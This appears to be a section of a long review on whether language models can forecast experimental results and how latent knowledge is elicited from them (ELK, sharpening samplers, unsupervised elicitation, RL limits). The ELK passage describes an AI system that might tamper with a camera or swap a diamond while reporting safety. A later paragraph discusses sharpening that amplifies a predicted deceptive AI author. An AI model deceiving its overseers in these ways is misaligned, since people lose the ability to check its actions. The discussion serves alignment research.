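The strictest check for leaks used ideas that nobody had published. Researchers had carried them out for another study, spending an average of more than 100 hours on each. The system was right in 21 of 33 comparisons, or 63.6 per cent. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

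Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering removed the benefit and lowered its accuracy to 48 per cent. Wen and colleagues suspect that its reasoning was too poor to learn from. Luo and colleagues had suggested, for neuroscience, that good forecasts combine many weak signals and that step-by-step reasoning doesn't help with this. If they are right, the answer to Christiano's question, at least for this kind of task, is that the model does its useful thinking internally and gains little from copying human steps.

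*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with data from public leaderboards. Smaller models trained on past outcomes matched or beat leading models that had not been trained this way. The study doesn't show that such forecasts help researchers choose better ideas.

### Harder tests in 2026

Models lose most of their advantage when they have to produce the result themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. About 40 per cent are multiple choice, 32 per cent require an answer in words, and 28 per cent require a number. Fifteen models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts scored about 20 per cent. The weakest models did little better than the 10 to 13 per cent expected from guessing on the multiple-choice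 questions and getting everything else wrong.

The experts were a reasonable comparison, since three quarters had doctorates and each answered questions in their own subfield. The best models therefore meet the weak standard by a few points, but the study doesn't test the other standards. To prevent leaks, Sehwag and colleagues switched off web search and used only papers published after March 2025. This cutoff date is a weaker safeguard for the newest models, which came out many months later.

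The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their predictions were correct about 5 per cent of the time when they thought a question was impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time when they thought it was very feasible. The models' predictions were correct about 20 per cent of the time, regardless of the feasibility or confidence they reported.

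In BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident. One possible reason is that Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the difference in perplexity between the two versions, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model that rates its confidence in words may be predicting how confident a person would sound, which is closer to Cunningham's first prompt. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

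In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as agents with web search, scientific software and up to eight hours for each task. Each agent ranked a set of experiments by predicted outcome, such as how much product each version of a chemical reaction would yield. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 0.478, though safety refusals left it with only 44 of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431 on all 100. Across all scored attempts, the agents typically put 64 per cent of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

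These figures could be somewhat low, because Tu and colleagues chose many of the tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in trial runs. They could also be too high if an agent found a published answer. The agents never had access to the measured results, and they were required to stop if they came across the source study. As a further check, Tu and colleagues added 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory experiments. Twelve of the thirteen model setups did significantly better than chance on these, so some of the forecasting ability is real. The study compares the agents with chance, not with scientists, so it can't show which of Cunningham's standards they meet.

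The agents' performance on the unpublished tasks depended heavily on what they had to predict. All thirteen setups ranked battery electrolytes by conductivity almost perfectly, with scores between 0.89 and 0.95. When ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they could withstand, none did much better than chance and some got the order largely backwards, with scores from −0.55 to 0.07.

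The agents' rankings also agreed more with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to simple shared rules, such as expecting an outcome to rise steadily with some property of the material. If the agents learned those rules from human papers, they may be giving scientists' usual opinion instead of predicting the measurements. GPT-6 Astra scored no better at its highest effort setting than at its medium one, although it typically ran almost five times as long.

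All these agents had training beyond prediction, and they wrote their rankings as answers to a question. Nobody appears to have scored base models by perplexity on reports of the same experiments, which would better test whether a pure predictor contains more information about the results than its written answers show.

### Discoveries latent in old abstracts

An older study suggests that published text can point to discoveries before anyone makes them. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues trained Word2vec on about 3.3 million abstracts. Word2vec is a small network that learns to predict which words appear near a given word. The trained network represents each word as a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings.

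They then ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn temperature differences into electricity. Some materials ranked high even though no abstract had mentioned them with thermoelectricity. One such compound appeared near words like "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which are also common in papers about thermoelectrics. This resembles the two-step questions about Glimmerhold, where the model had to combine facts from different experts.

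To test the rankings as forecasts, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a separate model for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts published before that year. The top 50 unstudied materials were on average eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to appear in the literature as thermoelectrics within the next five years. Some of that advantage came from avoiding obviously unsuitable materials. Compared with materials that had a band gap, which most thermoelectrics need, the top 50 were only three times as likely.

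The method's top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which researchers first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and which was among the best thermoelectrics known by 2019. Researchers suggested two of the others only after eight or nine years, and nobody had studied the remaining two by 2019. Using a separate model for each year rules out leaks from later papers. But no scientist made forecasts for comparison, so the study can't show which of the four standards the method meets. CuGaTe₂ suggests something like the super-strong standard, since the method apparently identified it before anyone had reported it as a thermoelectric. But it was one pick out of five, and some chemist may already have had the same idea.

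*Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design* (Radaković, Batalović and Novaković, 2026) cautions that embeddings can vary because the texts they are trained on contain such different information. A ranking from a single trained model may therefore be less stable than it looks.

### What scientists will find and what they would miss

A material counted as a success in that test if researchers later wrote about it as a thermoelectric, so the test measures how well the model predicts both what scientists will study and what works. Tshitoyan and colleagues checked quality separately. For the ten highest-ranked candidates with available data, an important measure of performance, calculated from physics, was on average 2.4 times as high as for known thermoelectrics.

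*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) showed how much it helps to predict the scientists themselves. Sourati and Evans replicated the 2019 method and compared it with one that used little of the papers' text but took into account who wrote them. Their program moved at random through a network of papers, from a property to a paper that mentioned it, then to one of that paper's authors or materials, then to another paper. Researchers studying a property were likely to come across the materials that the program often reached from it.

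The method roughly doubled the share of the top 50 predictions that scientists later reported for three properties of energy materials. For COVID-19, 36 to 38 per cent of the treatments it predicted entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent for the text-only method. One predicted treatment was the hormone progesterone. Very few earlier papers linked it to coronaviruses, but the program often connected the two through research on immunity and sex differences. The method could also predict who would make a discovery. Of the 50 scientists it ranked highest for thermoelectric materials, 40 per cent published such a discovery within a year.

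Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to look for hypotheses that scientists would miss, which they call "alien". A setting β, between −1 and 1, controls whether the program favours materials that researchers are likely to think of (negative values) or unlikely to think of (positive values). At β = 0, the program scores materials only on how plausible they look from the literature.

As β rose above zero, scientists became much less likely to make the predicted discoveries, and they generally took longer to make the ones they did. The predictions' quality, estimated from scientific theory or biological databases, held up until β reached about 0.4. The best balance was usually between 0.2 and 0.3, where the hypotheses were promising but unlikely to come from scientists. At some settings, the hypotheses scored higher on average than published discoveries. But these scores were only calculated,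 and nobody in the study tested the alien hypotheses in a laboratory.

A model asked to write next year's best paper on thermoelectrics is at the negative end of this scale, because it predicts what scientists will choose to study. An alien hypothesis is valuable because scientists are unlikely to think of it, which also makes it unlikely to appear in that paper. The user can get around this by choosing the experiment and asking the model only for the result. Scientists' habits then don't limit which experiments the model can be asked about, although it may predict the results of unusual experiments badly because its training data contains few like them.

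### From forecasts to discoveries

A model that is good at choosing between two possible results can still be poor at picking the few successes from a long list. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 compounds work, and a model classifies 80 per cent of both the good and the bad ones correctly, which is about the models' accuracy on BrainBench. It will select 80 compounds that work and 19,980 that don't. A laboratory that tests the selected compounds will find about one success in every 250 tests, compared with one in 1,000 if it chose at random.

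Saving three quarters of the laboratory work would be valuable, but someone still has to list the candidates and run the tests. In materials science, a program can list thousands of compounds. A new theory or a new kind of experiment is much harder to find this way, because someone has to invent it before the model can evaluate it.

A forecast also doesn't include an explanation. Luo and colleagues expect that human scientists will still have to supply the explanations even if models take over the forecasting. If a user asks the model why Venus will be at 43 degrees, it will predict what an astronomer who doesn't know about the cycle would say. People would have to work out the explanation from many forecasts or find it in the model's internal representations.

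## Getting answers the model knows but no person would write

Suppose a model forecasts the position of Venus correctly but explains the forecast as a mistaken astronomer would. The model has latent knowledge, which is knowledge it represents internally but doesn't state in its answers. Researchers call any method of getting such knowledge, or an ability the model already has, into the output elicitation. If elicitation works, a user has less need to condition the model on a wiser author or a later date, because the answer is already in the network. But a pure predictor writes what people would write, so the user may have to go outside the distribution of human writing to get that answer.

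### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known description of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system uses a predictor that takes a camera's video so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet its predicted video would look fine.

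The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict that video correctly, so it seems natural to ask it what happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider adding a second output to the network, called the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they can't follow.

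This training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms and answers from that. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. They give identical answers in every case that people understand, so the training data can't distinguish them unless it contains human mistakes, which favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 examples and get 10 wrong, the direct translator matches 990 of the labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would always produce the simulator, but they want a method that works even in the worst case.

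A language model trained only to predict human text is a human simulator by design. If a prompt describes the video and asks where the diamond is, the most accurate prediction is what someone who had watched the video would answer. Prompting for a cleverer author doesn't help much if that author has the same evidence.

A user can give the author better evidence, though, for example by asking for the report of an inspector who opens the vault the next morning. The model must then predict what the inspector saw, as with the sightings of Venus. This brings out some latent knowledge without leaving the human distribution. It doesn't work if nobody would ever check, or if the same trick would fool the inspector. It also doesn't help with knowledge that no observation would reveal, such as why a certain approach to a proof is hopeless.

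### Selection, reweighting and retraining

Other methods change how the model produces its output. They depart from the human distribution to different degrees:

- **Selection** draws several samples from the predictor and keeps the one that a judge or a program scores highest.
- **Reweighting** leaves the network alone but samples texts with probabilities that differ from the network's own. Low temperature, which acted like a majority vote in chess, is the simplest case.
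- **Retraining** changes the network itself to do well on a new objective, such as getting correct answers.

Researchers often measure the size of such a change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(y) is the predictor's probability for a text y, and Q(y) is the probability after the change, the divergence is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)),

where the sum runs over all texts. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the best of n samples, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists alongside bounds for several other measures. For 64 samples, that is about 3.2 nats.

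A small divergence doesn't guarantee that a person would have written the output. The divergence is an average over all outputs, so it can stay small even if a method makes a few very unlikely texts common. The table shows this for a text that the predictor would write once in 10⁹ samples.

| Method | Divergence | Highest possible chance of this text |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 samples | At most 3.2 nats | 64 in 10⁹ |
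| Any reweighting or retraining with the same divergence | 3.2 nats | About 18% |
| Conditioning on a mark that one text in 10⁴ carries | 9.2 nats | 1 in 10⁵ |

Selection can return the text only if it is among the 64 samples. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which also appears in the bounds of *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) and is at most np. Reweighting and retraining have no such limit, so they can concentrate the whole change on one text. Conditioning on the mark has the largest divergence in the table, because conditioning on a mark of probability P(C) always gives a divergence of −ln P(C). Yet its output is exactly the predictor's forecast of what people write on pages with that mark. The divergence therefore measures how much the probabilities have changed, not whether a person would have written the result.

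The measure also uses the model's probabilities as its baseline, rather than how likely people are to write a text. If the model gives far too high a probability to a text that hardly anyone would write, a method can return that text often and still diverge little from the model.

Selection is the mildest of the three, since it only returns texts that the predictor wrote as predictions of people. But it brings out latent knowledge only if the judge can recognise a correct answer. A proof checker can recognise a valid proof, but someone who has only the video can't tell that the one report in 64 describing a fake diamond is the right one. If the predictor scores the reports as a human judge would, it is acting as a human simulator again. A weak judge can also make the output worse. If one sample in 50 contains an error more convincing than any sound answer, a judge who picks the most convincing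 of 64 samples will pick one with such an error 73 per cent of the time.

### Sharpening whole texts

Reweighting doesn't need a judge, because it uses only probabilities that the network already assigns. Low temperature sharpens these probabilities one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead sharpens the probabilities of whole texts, by raising each text's probability p to a power α and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

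The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. The second has a probability of 0.6 and six equally likely continuations, so each of those six answers has a probability of 0.1. If α is 4, sharpening whole answers gives the first answer a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and the other six a combined weight of 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006, so the first answer's probability rises to about 98 per cent. If we sharpen only the opening token, the weights are 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, and the first answer's probability falls to about 16 per cent. Low temperature can therefore lead a model into an opening that is likely only because many unlikely answers begin that way.

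Nobody can calculate the rescaled probabilities directly, because there are far too many possible texts. Karan and Du approximate them with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard statistical method. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It compares the two versions by their sharpened probabilities, correcting for how likely each was to come up as a rewrite. It always keeps the new version if it does better in this comparison, and sometimes keeps it even if it does worse. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next block. On their mathematics problems, this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) proposes a variant that uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

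The table shows the percentage of problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The last row gives results for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
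| Sharpening whole texts | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Without any training, the sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and did slightly better in programming, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered. Low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain in mathematics. The sampler's largest lead over reinforcement learning was nearly 60 points in programming, with another model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That lead is less impressive than it sounds, because the model's programming score had fallen from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent during reinforcement learning. The model had also had further training before the experiment, so it wasn't a pure predictor.

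These results show that a single plain sample can badly understate a base model's ability. The answers are still within human ability, since people wrote the problems and know the solutions.

Sharpening relies on the best answer being among the most likely individual texts. In the earlier example of a correct answer split between four wordings, sharpening whole texts with α = 4 reduces that answer's share from 60 per cent to 7 per cent. Sharpening works better in mathematics, probably because a solution can go wrong in many different ways. Even there, Karan and Du found that raising α above 4 did not help, and they note that the most likely text isn't necessarily the best reasoned.

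For the same reason, sharpening does little to help in the diamond example. If most people who watched the video would report that the diamond is safe, the model assigns a low probability to a report that it is fake, and sharpening lowers that probability further.

Sharpening could also undermine the rule against predicting AI authors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a 99 per cent chance to human authors, spread evenly over a million possible papers, and a 1 per cent chance to a deceptive AI, spread evenly over a thousand. Each of the AI's papers is then about ten times as likely as each human one, and sharpening with α = 4 raises the AI's share from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Nobody seems to have tested whether a predicted AI's writing would vary less than people's, but a developer should find out before sharpening a model that might predict an AI author.

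### Answers that support each other

Karan and Du's sampler deals with one answer at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of answers that fit together. They start with a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and use the model itself to label each one true or false. A set of labels gets the score

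U = w × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and labels) − number of contradictions,

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and w is a weight. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea. The second part rules out simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true. Without it, the program might just give every claim the same label.

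The search begins with eight random labels. The program then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up, and occasionally even if it doesn't. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels or put them in a prompt as examples.

The most relevant test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 90.9 per cent after training on its own labels, and 92.0 per cent after training on the correct ones. When Wen and colleagues simply asked the base models in their study, the answers were often no better than guesses. The trained model's scores were so good that they checked whether correct labels had reached the program, and one of them reproduced the findings independently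 with different code.

This is good evidence that a base model can tell the truth from popular errors even when it doesn't do so in its answers. But the people who wrote the test knew the correct answers, so those answers are still within the human distribution. The model did better than people at deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators' labels were 60 per cent accurate on 100 test examples, while the model scored about 80 per cent with its own labels, almost the same as with correct ones. Wen and colleagues chose this task to measure an ability the model already had. They compared the model only with ordinary annotators, so the result doesn't show that it would beat people who study writing styles.

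A model may also be more accurate than human readers without leaving the human distribution. The dataset's labels are facts the bloggers stated about themselves rather than readers' guesses, so a perfect predictor of such records would do better than the readers.

A developer limited to conditioning could use the search to find a good conditional, by putting the labels into a prompt and leaving the network unchanged. A page with a hundred accurate labels looks like the work of someone who knows the subject, so a predictor should continue it accurately. Training the network on the labels goes beyond conditioning, and so does the experiment Wen and colleagues ran with Claude 4 Sonnet. They used labels from its base model to train a second model to score answers, then trained an assistant by reinforcement learning on those scores. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained from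 human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

### When the labels agree on the wrong thing

The method can only find an idea the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and its labels were no better than chance.

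A more serious problem is that errors can be coherent too. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory in which methods like this one favour the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. If nearly everyone in the training data shares a mistake, answers based on that mistake support each other. For example, if every textbook in the training data gives the same wrong explanation of a disease, labels that accept the explanation will probably score higher than labels that reject it.

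*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several related methods on data designed to mislead them. One task was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, picked at random. Another task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct. All but one family of methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. The methods seem to have mostly picked up whatever distinction was most prominent to the model, regardless of what the prompt asked for.

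The methods also assigned roughly as much confidence to political value judgements as to arithmetic, although only the arithmetic had right answers. Combining several methods, or adding some easy examples with known answers, sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the network, so their results don't cover Wen and colleagues' full procedure. They included a prompting method that needs less compute and, according to earlier work, produces labels of similar accuracy.

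When nobody can answer a question, there are no correct labels to check these methods against. If the model acts as a human simulator and labels claims by what experts believe instead of by what is true, its labels may still look perfectly consistent, and nobody will notice the error. For now, labels on such questions are more useful as suggestions for people to check than as answers.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

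Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers departs more clearly from prediction. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If this only makes the model use its existing abilities more often, a user can get the same abilities from a pure predictor by drawing more samples.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare models before and after such training. For example, a base model with a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem per attempt would score 2 per cent with one attempt and 99 per cent with 256. A retrained model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest would score 50 per cent in both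 cases.

Their results followed this pattern, though less dramatically. The retrained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its retrained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On a set of hard competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the retrained model solved. For two of these problems, the base model already assigned quite high probability to the retrained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning. They found that training on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend what a model could solve.

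With enough attempts, some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems on an easier test, the base model had produced at least one properly reasoned solution. They acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually solve any problem given an astronomically large number of attempts, so the claim is meaningful only for realistic numbers such as 128 or 1,024.

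They also tried adding a penalty for KL divergence, which keeps the retrained model's probabilities closer to those of the original. With one attempt, the model did about as well as it did without the penalty, but with 128 attempts it did much worse, even though one might expect the penalty to preserve the range of problems the model can solve.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. The training commits the model to one approach to these problems too early, and the model loses other approaches that sometimes worked. The paper proposes a way to prevent this but doesn't claim its method finds any approach the base model lacked.

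### New skills made from old ones

The main reply is that combining old skills can be a new skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models acquire such skills during reinforcement learning. They tested this with rules that transform strings of letters. For example, suppose f removes the first letter of a string and g reverses the string. A model that can apply f and g separately may still fail at f(g(abc)), which requires turning "abc" into "cba" and then into "ba".

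Other recent work supports this reply. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs also improved on chains of three. However, the study measured that improvement by average accuracy over eight attempts, which doesn't show whether the base model would have caught up given many more attempts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise attributes the benefits of reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems to new combinations of familiar steps.

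*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which the gains from reinforcement learning depended on which ways of reasoning a model had already learned. The experiment used a small model trained on an artificial kind of arithmetic. Some problems required carrying out a list of operations, and others required working out the starting number from the result. One version learned to reason only forwards from the start, another only backwards from the end, and a third learned both. Before reinforcement learning, all three solved about 80 per cent of the easier problems. Afterwards, on harder problems, the forward version levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward version at about 50 per cent, while the version that had learned both reached at least 95 per cent.

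The third version had learned which method suited which problem. Reinforcement learning also made the known methods more reliable on longer problems, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods. Part of the dispute is about what counts as new, because they consider chaining more steps together an improvement of an old method, whereas Yuan and colleagues consider combining steps a new skill.

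The result for a pure predictor depends on how often the base model would produce the combination. Suppose the base model gets each step of a problem right half the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 95 per cent. The table shows how often the model then solves a whole problem.

| Length of problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1 in 1,024 | 60% |
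| 30 steps | About 1 in a billion | 21% |

On the ten-step problem, Yue and colleagues would find that the base model could already reach the solution and that reinforcement learning had only made it more frequent. On the thirty-step problem, the base model would in practice never succeed, so the same improvement would look like a new ability. Yue and colleagues mostly tested fairly small models on problems with short written answers, so their results can't settle what happens in long research projects. They suggest that larger-scale training, or training in which a model acts over many steps, might go further.

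During reinforcement learning, a model also learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward of zero. Training has to build up from problems the model sometimes solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

This partly supports Hubinger and colleagues' guess that later training mostly directs abilities the base model already has. A developer limited to conditioning and selection would mainly spend more money on short problems with checkable answers, because the predictor needs more samples. The developer might be unable to get the model to solve long problems at all.

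Checking every step would recover much of it. In the thirty-step example, someone who could recognise each correct step and resample only the wrong ones would need about 60 attempts at single steps instead of a billion at the whole problem. Each step would still be something a person might write. In research, though, people often don't find out which early steps were wrong until the end of a project.
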